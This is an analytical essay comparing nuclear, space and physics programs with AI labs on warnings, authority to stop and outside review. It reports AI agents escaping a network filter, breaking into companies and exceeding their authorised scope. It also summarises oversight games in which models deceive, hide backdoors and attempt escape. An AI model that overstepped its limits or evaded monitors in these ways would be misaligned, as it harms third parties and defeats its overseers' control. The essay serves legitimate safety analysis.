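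- On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.
- OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to work in, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September.

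Most of these pauses followed an incident. The decision on GPT-6.1 is better evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a failed test prompted it. But a company can still run a model after shelving its release. The July agents were being tested inside OpenAI, so a model can do harm before any customer has it.

Anthropic's record complicates any forecast based on written commitments. In February it abandoned its pledge to pause, and in August it paused some of its work. A careless reader would have expected too much caution under the old policy and too little under the new one.

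Nobody outside these companies had the power to make them stop. The people who halted the training could also restart it, and OpenAI resumed its largest run ten days after announcing the two-week pause. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September was voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". But outside review was growing, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let third-party evaluators work inside their laboratories. METR investigated the July attack thoroughly, but only after it had happened. Hausman's explanation for safer reactors depends on a regulator with the power to close them, and AI developers in the United States had no such regulator.

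The length of the pauses is harder to weigh. NASA didn't fly for 32 months after Challenger, and CERN's collider was out of action for 14 months after the helium leak, while OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks. But the public programs had lost a crew or wrecked a machine, and OpenAI had not. A fairer comparison would be with a public program's response to a near miss under competition, and the record has few such cases. One is NASA before Challenger, which kept flying for years despite damaged seals while it competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites.

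The public also knows about the July break-in partly because the victim was free to speak. If a joint laboratory's agents broke into a company in the same way, that company could still complain. The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was doing so. But if a treaty gave the joint laboratory the immunities that CERN has, the commission would probably need the member states' consent to investigate it.

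## What carries over from reactors and accelerators to an AI lab

AI companies have left a public record of how they behaved in 2026. A joint laboratory has none, so any forecast about one depends on how closely it would resemble the five older programs. Four questions apply to all five programs: whether warnings reached the people who decided, whether anyone had the authority to stop the work, whether outsiders reviewed the safety argument, and how strong the schedule pressure was. A comparison with AI also requires asking whether people could have calculated the danger from the science they already had, and whether the program could have achieved its purpose without the dangerous step.

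| | Manhattan Project (igniting the air) | Soviet RBMK reactors | Space Shuttle | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did warnings reach the deciders? | Yes among the physicists; apparently not the political leaders | Designers knew by 1983; operators never learned why it mattered | Booster managers kept them from senior officials | Yes on black holes; nobody noticed the weak joints in time | Yes, managers and the regulator both knew |
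| Who could stop? | The army; nobody had to try | Operators, with a shutdown system that was itself dangerous | Managers; safety staff had no direct authority | CERN's managers and Council | The French regulator, which used its power |
| Outside review | None before the test | None with real independence | Little until after each accident | Public safety case, mostly in-house reviewers, many outside critics | French regulator |
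| Schedule pressure | Low in 1942, intense by 1945 | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Could people calculate the hazard? | Yes, with a huge margin | Yes in principle, but nobody finished the work | Roughly, from tests and past flights | Yes, from theory and the survival of stars | Mostly |
| Could the mission succeed without the dangerous step? | No, the bomb had to explode | Yes, the test could wait | Yes, by launching on a warmer day | Partly; half the design energy was enough to find the Higgs boson | Yes, the welding could wait |

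### What goes with good conduct

CERN and ITER behaved best, and NASA and the Soviet institutes worst. The Manhattan Project is harder to rank. Its physicists took seriously the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they answered it correctly, but almost nobody could have caught the mistake if they had been wrong.

The clearest difference between the good cases and the bad ones is outside review. Before their accidents, neither the RBMK nor the Shuttle had a reviewer who was independent of the program, saw the evidence and had the power to act on it. CERN published its safety argument, and ITER had to satisfy the French regulator. Schedule pressure also fits the pattern, since it was strong at Chernobyl and NASA.

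The ability to wait only partly explains why some of these projects were safer than others. CERN and ITER could wait without losing much, and to some extent they did. But the Chernobyl engineers could also have postponed their test until another shutdown, and NASA could have launched Challenger a few days later. Being able to wait only helps if someone with the authority to delay believes there is a reason to. Similarly, being able to analyze a risk does not ensure that anyone will. The Kurchatov Institute warned that closer analysis of the RBMK reactor would probably reveal more dangers, but nobody in authority made the designers do it. At ITER, the regulator could refuse permission until it saw the results.

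All of this rests on five programs, which is very little evidence. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with good conduct, and each program has it or lacks it by the toss of a coin. The chance that it still matches the split between good and bad programs exactly, in one direction or the other, is 1 in 16. With six such features, the chance of at least one exact match is about 32%. The actual risk of a misleading match is higher, because anyone who fills in the table already knows how each program turned out, and "strong" schedule pressure is easier to see in a program that killed people.

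Besides the difference in outside scrutiny, CERN and ITER belong to several states and had no regular service to deliver, unlike NASA and the Soviet ministries. Five cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

Ord asks readers of his study of the bomb to treat it "not as a map to one's destination" but as a traveller's account of a nearby land, which can alert them to dangers they hadn't thought of. He notes that developing a technology involves so much chance that it might not go the same way twice, even in the same circumstances. He also calls the bomb something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. Comparing their efforts helps to explain what slowed some countries down, but we can learn little from it about how a project behaves when it reaches the dangerous step, because only the United States got that far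 during the war.

In 2022, Ord hoped that technologies such as AI would not lead to a similar arms race, because they were not weapons and the world was not on the brink of total war. Avoiding one looks less likely now, since a commission advising Congress has asked for a program to race to AGI.

### A hazard that nobody can bound

LA-602 assumed dangerous values for the unknown quantities and still found that a nuclear reaction could not spread through the atmosphere. The collider safety reviews made a similar argument using dense stars. Both arguments relied on limits set by well-tested physics, such as the size of a nucleus or the age of a white dwarf. No accepted theory sets limits on what aims a trained AI system might acquire or how well it might hide them, so a developer who assumes the worst about every unknown will conclude that the system escapes.

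Max Tegmark, the physicist who with Bostrom found a flaw in the early collider arguments, wants AI companies to calculate the risk anyway. He helped develop the "Compton constant", which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines as "the probability that powerful AI will escape human control". Here "powerful AI" means artificial superintelligence. The constant is named after Arthur Compton's supposed estimate of the chance of igniting the air.

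"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" is about using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. It describes four games between language models in which one side, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to maintain it. In Mafia, one of five players is a liar whom the others try to identify. In Debate, a judge hears two AI debaters and decides which is right. Backdoor Code is about hiding and detecting deliberate flaws in software, and Wargames simulates an AI system trying to break out.

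They rate the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten times for every loss. A Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini therefore succeeds about 9% of the time. They then measure how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

This lets them estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every link has to hold. In the simplest version, where skill rises point for point with general ability, the chance that the whole chain holds is

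(1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400))^(−*n*)

where *G* is how far the final system exceeds the first overseer in general ability, *D* is how far it exceeds it in skill at the game, and *n* is the number of links.

If a system is 400 points ahead in general ability and the game favours neither side, *D* is also 400. A single overseer then succeeds 9% of the time, and a chain of two about 6%. If the game instead favours the Guard enough to bring *D* to zero, a single overseer succeeds half the time and a chain of two about 58% of the time. So the chain helps when spotting deception is easier than deceiving, and nobody knows whether that will be true of a superintelligence.

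Engels and colleagues estimate, using the trends they measured and the best number of links for each game, that oversight of a system 400 points ahead would succeed from 9.4% of the time in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

### Where the 90% comes from

PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark found it 90% likely that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. The article doesn't explain how he reached the figure, and the main text of the paper doesn't give it as an estimate of the Compton constant. The nearest result is the one for Wargames, where a success rate of 9.4% implies failure about 91% of the time. If the 90% comes from there, it depends on several assumptions:

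- the system is about 400 points ahead of its first overseer, since a larger gap makes failure more likely and a smaller one less likely
- a real escape resembles the wargame more than it resembles Debate, which would give about 48%
- the measured trends continue in a straight line for models stronger than any that played
- the links in the chain fail independently of one another
- developers build and run the system, whatever the estimate

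Engels and colleagues acknowledge many of their study's weaknesses. They tested only single steps of oversight, and in practice one failure might make the next more or less likely. They told the models to deceive instead of training them to, which may understate how well a hostile system would do. Chatbot Arena ratings also measure ability imperfectly. Engels and colleagues say their framework would estimate the Compton constant if applied to more realistic settings, which is a more modest claim than a 90% chance of disaster.

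A more basic objection is that nobody is known to depend on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories and government testers have begun to apply AI control, a set of techniques meant to contain a model even if it is trying to subvert them. But according to the same paper, nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case, a full argument that such controls are sufficient for deploying a powerful model that might be misaligned. CERN, by contrast, had a complete safety argument that its critics could dispute.

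Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI cover nearly the whole range from zero to one. Engels and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, as considering it negligible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10% to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern AI, has put it high enough to make loss of control the expected result. Specialists in the collider dispute agreed on the physics and argued about how much assurance it gave, whereas AI specialists disagree about the probability of losing control.

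The Compton constant is oddly named, since Compton's figure probably never came from a calculation. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000, ten times the one in Pearl Buck's article. PC Gamer gives it as slightly less than one in three million.

"They have to calculate the percentage," Tegmark told reporters. Requiring this calculation would be useful if it made companies publish their assumptions, so that others could find the bad ones, as Kent did at Brookhaven. It would do harm if officials treated the percentage like the ignition result. The argument behind a low figure from a wargame could be wrong at any step, and a regulator could not check the figure against evidence like the survival of stars, which physicists used to check collider safety.

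The same paper contains a formula that is more useful for judging an institution. Suppose a laboratory oversees a new and more powerful system once in every period τ, and each time has a probability *p* of permanently losing control. The chance that it still has control after a time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ). If *p* is 1% and the laboratory does this monthly, it has an even chance of losing control within about six years. If *p* is 10%, it reaches even odds in under seven months. Nobody knows *p*, but whatever its value, a laboratory that introduces new systems half as often takes twice as long to reach even odds. Authority to stop and freedom from schedule pressure would both help a laboratory slow down.

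### Accidents that teach

Engineers have made reactors and aircraft safer partly by studying failures. The De Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, broke up in flight three times in the early 1950s, and its makers then strengthened the cabin. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in the last 50 years. The worst failure of an AI system might leave nobody able to study it and make repairs.

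AI laboratories do have smaller failures to study. On the news program Democracy Now!, Tegmark called the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies a "canary in the coal mine". METR could reconstruct much of what those agents did. A system better at hiding its aims would leave less evidence, so lessons from weak systems may stop applying when they matter most. Yudkowsky has the same dispute with Christiano and others over how much developers can learn by trial and error.

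The older programs also show that organizations don't always learn from accidents they survive. The operators at Chernobyl could have learned a great deal from the 1975 accident at Leningrad if anyone had told them its cause. NASA drew the wrong conclusion from damaged seals because the Shuttles returned safely. If an AI laboratory gets only a few informative failures, it matters more that it learns from each one.

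Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well when harm is quick and visible and falls on the customer, as in aviation, but badly when it is slow to appear or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. He expects many dangers of superintelligence to be of the second kind. This is an argument for public ownership, since a government has to care about harm to all its citizens, while a company may care mainly about its customers. But the Soviet government bore most of the cost of Chernobyl, and expecting to bear it hadn't made the government careful.

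### When the product is the hazard

An AI lab's product is the model itself, and the abilities that make a model useful are often the ones that make it dangerous. A nuclear power station sells electricity and keeps the dangerous part, the reactor, inside the building. CERN produces knowledge about particles, which nobody can use to make the black holes that some people feared its collider would create.

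Nielsen gives an example from biology. The Arc Institute trained a model called Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes, but left out viruses that infect people and other complex organisms, so that the model would be bad at designing them. He thinks anyone could almost certainly undo this by training the model further on those viruses. Gene-therapy companies would have good reason to, because their treatments use viruses that infect people. He compares trying to make a powerful AI system safe to trying to make matches safe. Societies protect themselves from fire mainly through building codes, better materials and alarms.

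If he is right, a careful laboratory protects people only until somebody copies its work or repeats it without the safeguards. Safety culture would matter less than security and the rules for everyone else. He may underrate a laboratory with a monopoly, which could keep the model on its own computers and refuse to let customers retrain it.

The overlap between product and hazard also makes outside review harder. CERN could publish its whole safety case because nothing in it would help a rival build a better collider. An honest safety case for an AI system might describe abilities that a thief would want or methods that a competitor could copy. The laboratory would therefore have a legitimate reason for secrecy, but secrecy would also help it avoid scrutiny, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why it was withholding information.

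The danger also starts before release, during testing and perhaps during training, so requiring permission only at release would be too late. The closest equivalent to ITER's hold point would be a requirement to get permission before starting a training run.

Whether an AI laboratory could succeed without the dangerous step depends on what its founders want from it. If they want better medicines and scientific tools, it might achieve most of that with systems well short of superintelligence. Brundage's plan has something like this as a fallback. MacAskill's project is meant to develop helpful abilities before dangerous ones, but his note for Forethought lists building superintelligence as its last task, so, like the Manhattan Project, it could not complete its mission without taking the dangerous step.

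### A coalition led by the United States

MacAskill's coalition would share several features with ITER. Its members would own shares, have weighted votes and each host some of the equipment, with half of the data centres in the United States. Spreading the equipment out should cause fewer defects than it did at ITER, since data centres don't have to fit together like the sectors of a vacuum vessel. But a thief who got into one data centre might steal what all the members owned, and Forethought lists the larger number of actors as a security disadvantage.

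The design lacks the feature that worked best at ITER, an outside regulator that can refuse permission. The members could add one by putting the project under its host's law, as the ITER agreement does. But the main host would be the United States, which would also have 52% of the votes and an interest in its own companies doing the work. France hosts ITER but does not control it. A regulator in one of the smaller founding countries might be more independent, if the United States would agree to obey it.

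The founders would have some power of their own to stop the project. Besides the kill switches, Forethought proposes encrypting the finished model's weights and giving each founder a part, so that nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would be a stronger control than any that CERN's host countries have. But it works best for a finished model, because the weights would have to be usable on some computer during training and testing.

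Warnings would pass through a contractor's managers, much as they did at Thiokol before the Challenger launch. A contractor on the world's largest AI project would have more to lose than Thiokol did.

The coalition's greatest advantage over the companies and NASA is that its monopoly would relieve schedule pressure. How long the relief lasted would depend partly on how the project began. In Forethought's note, MacAskill thinks governments are more likely to create such a project if American leaders believe an intelligence explosion is a real possibility. Frightened governments would then be setting up a laboratory in a hurry, whereas CERN's founders had years to debate theirs.

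His draft treaty defines a safe model partly as one that the project has tested extensively "in order to minimise the risk of loss of control". It gives no number for that risk, which is reasonable when nobody can calculate one. But without a number, people who want to go ahead can say they have minimised the risk as far as anyone could. Kent wanted scientists to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed an experiment. The AI project's members could at least agree in advance on which test results would stop a training run.

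### A secret program that lets allies in

The other design starts from the American commission's proposal for a program like the Manhattan Project. The United States could run such a program in secret and invite allies to send scientists and money, as Britain and Canada did in the 1940s. It would count as an international AI project only if the allies also got meaningful oversight, and the Manhattan Project gives them little reason to expect that.

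An international AI lab might inherit the best habit of the Manhattan Project's physicists, who could raise a frightening idea and have first-rate colleagues check it within weeks. That worked in 1942, when the answer would not delay the project. The later part of the war is less encouraging. The physicists had originally hurried because Germany might build the bomb first. Nielsen writes that Joseph Rotblat was the only one to leave once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing it, and that the project's head of security then falsely accused him of spying.

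Secrecy would also bring back some of the Soviet problems. One government would build the systems, run them and decide whether they were safe, and people at one site might never learn of a failure at another. Nielsen cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that officials with access to secrets come to ignore anyone without it, even when the outsider has noticed something important. Secrecy also failed to keep out the people it was aimed at, since Soviet spies had what Ord calls "dramatic success" against the bomb program.

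Hastings-Woodhouse proposes institutions that would help with some of this. She would require staff to report a dangerous ability well before it reached the level at which work must pause, so that leaders had time to think. Her channel for dissent would have to resolve each complaint. Such a rule would have required NASA to answer Leon Ray's memos about the booster joints, which apparently got no reply. She also suggests legal protection for staff who reasonably believe that disclosing something would make a catastrophe less likely, though an American law of this kind might not cover a British scientist on loan.

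Her board, auditors and risk monitors would improve how warnings are passed on and give more people the authority to stop work, but they would all still be inside one government's project and would not provide outside review. Allies could provide some, as the British did when they corrected the Americans about slow neutrons, but only if some of their experts stayed off the main team. According to Ord, even that correction was nearly lost because the head of the American program filed the British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British program, had to fly over to find out why nobody had answered.

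An ally could therefore keep a separate team at home, give it full access to the project's test results, and insist that the team's findings go directly to the people who approve each training run. This would keep some of the ally's best researchers out of the main laboratory, which would be hardest to justify in a race.
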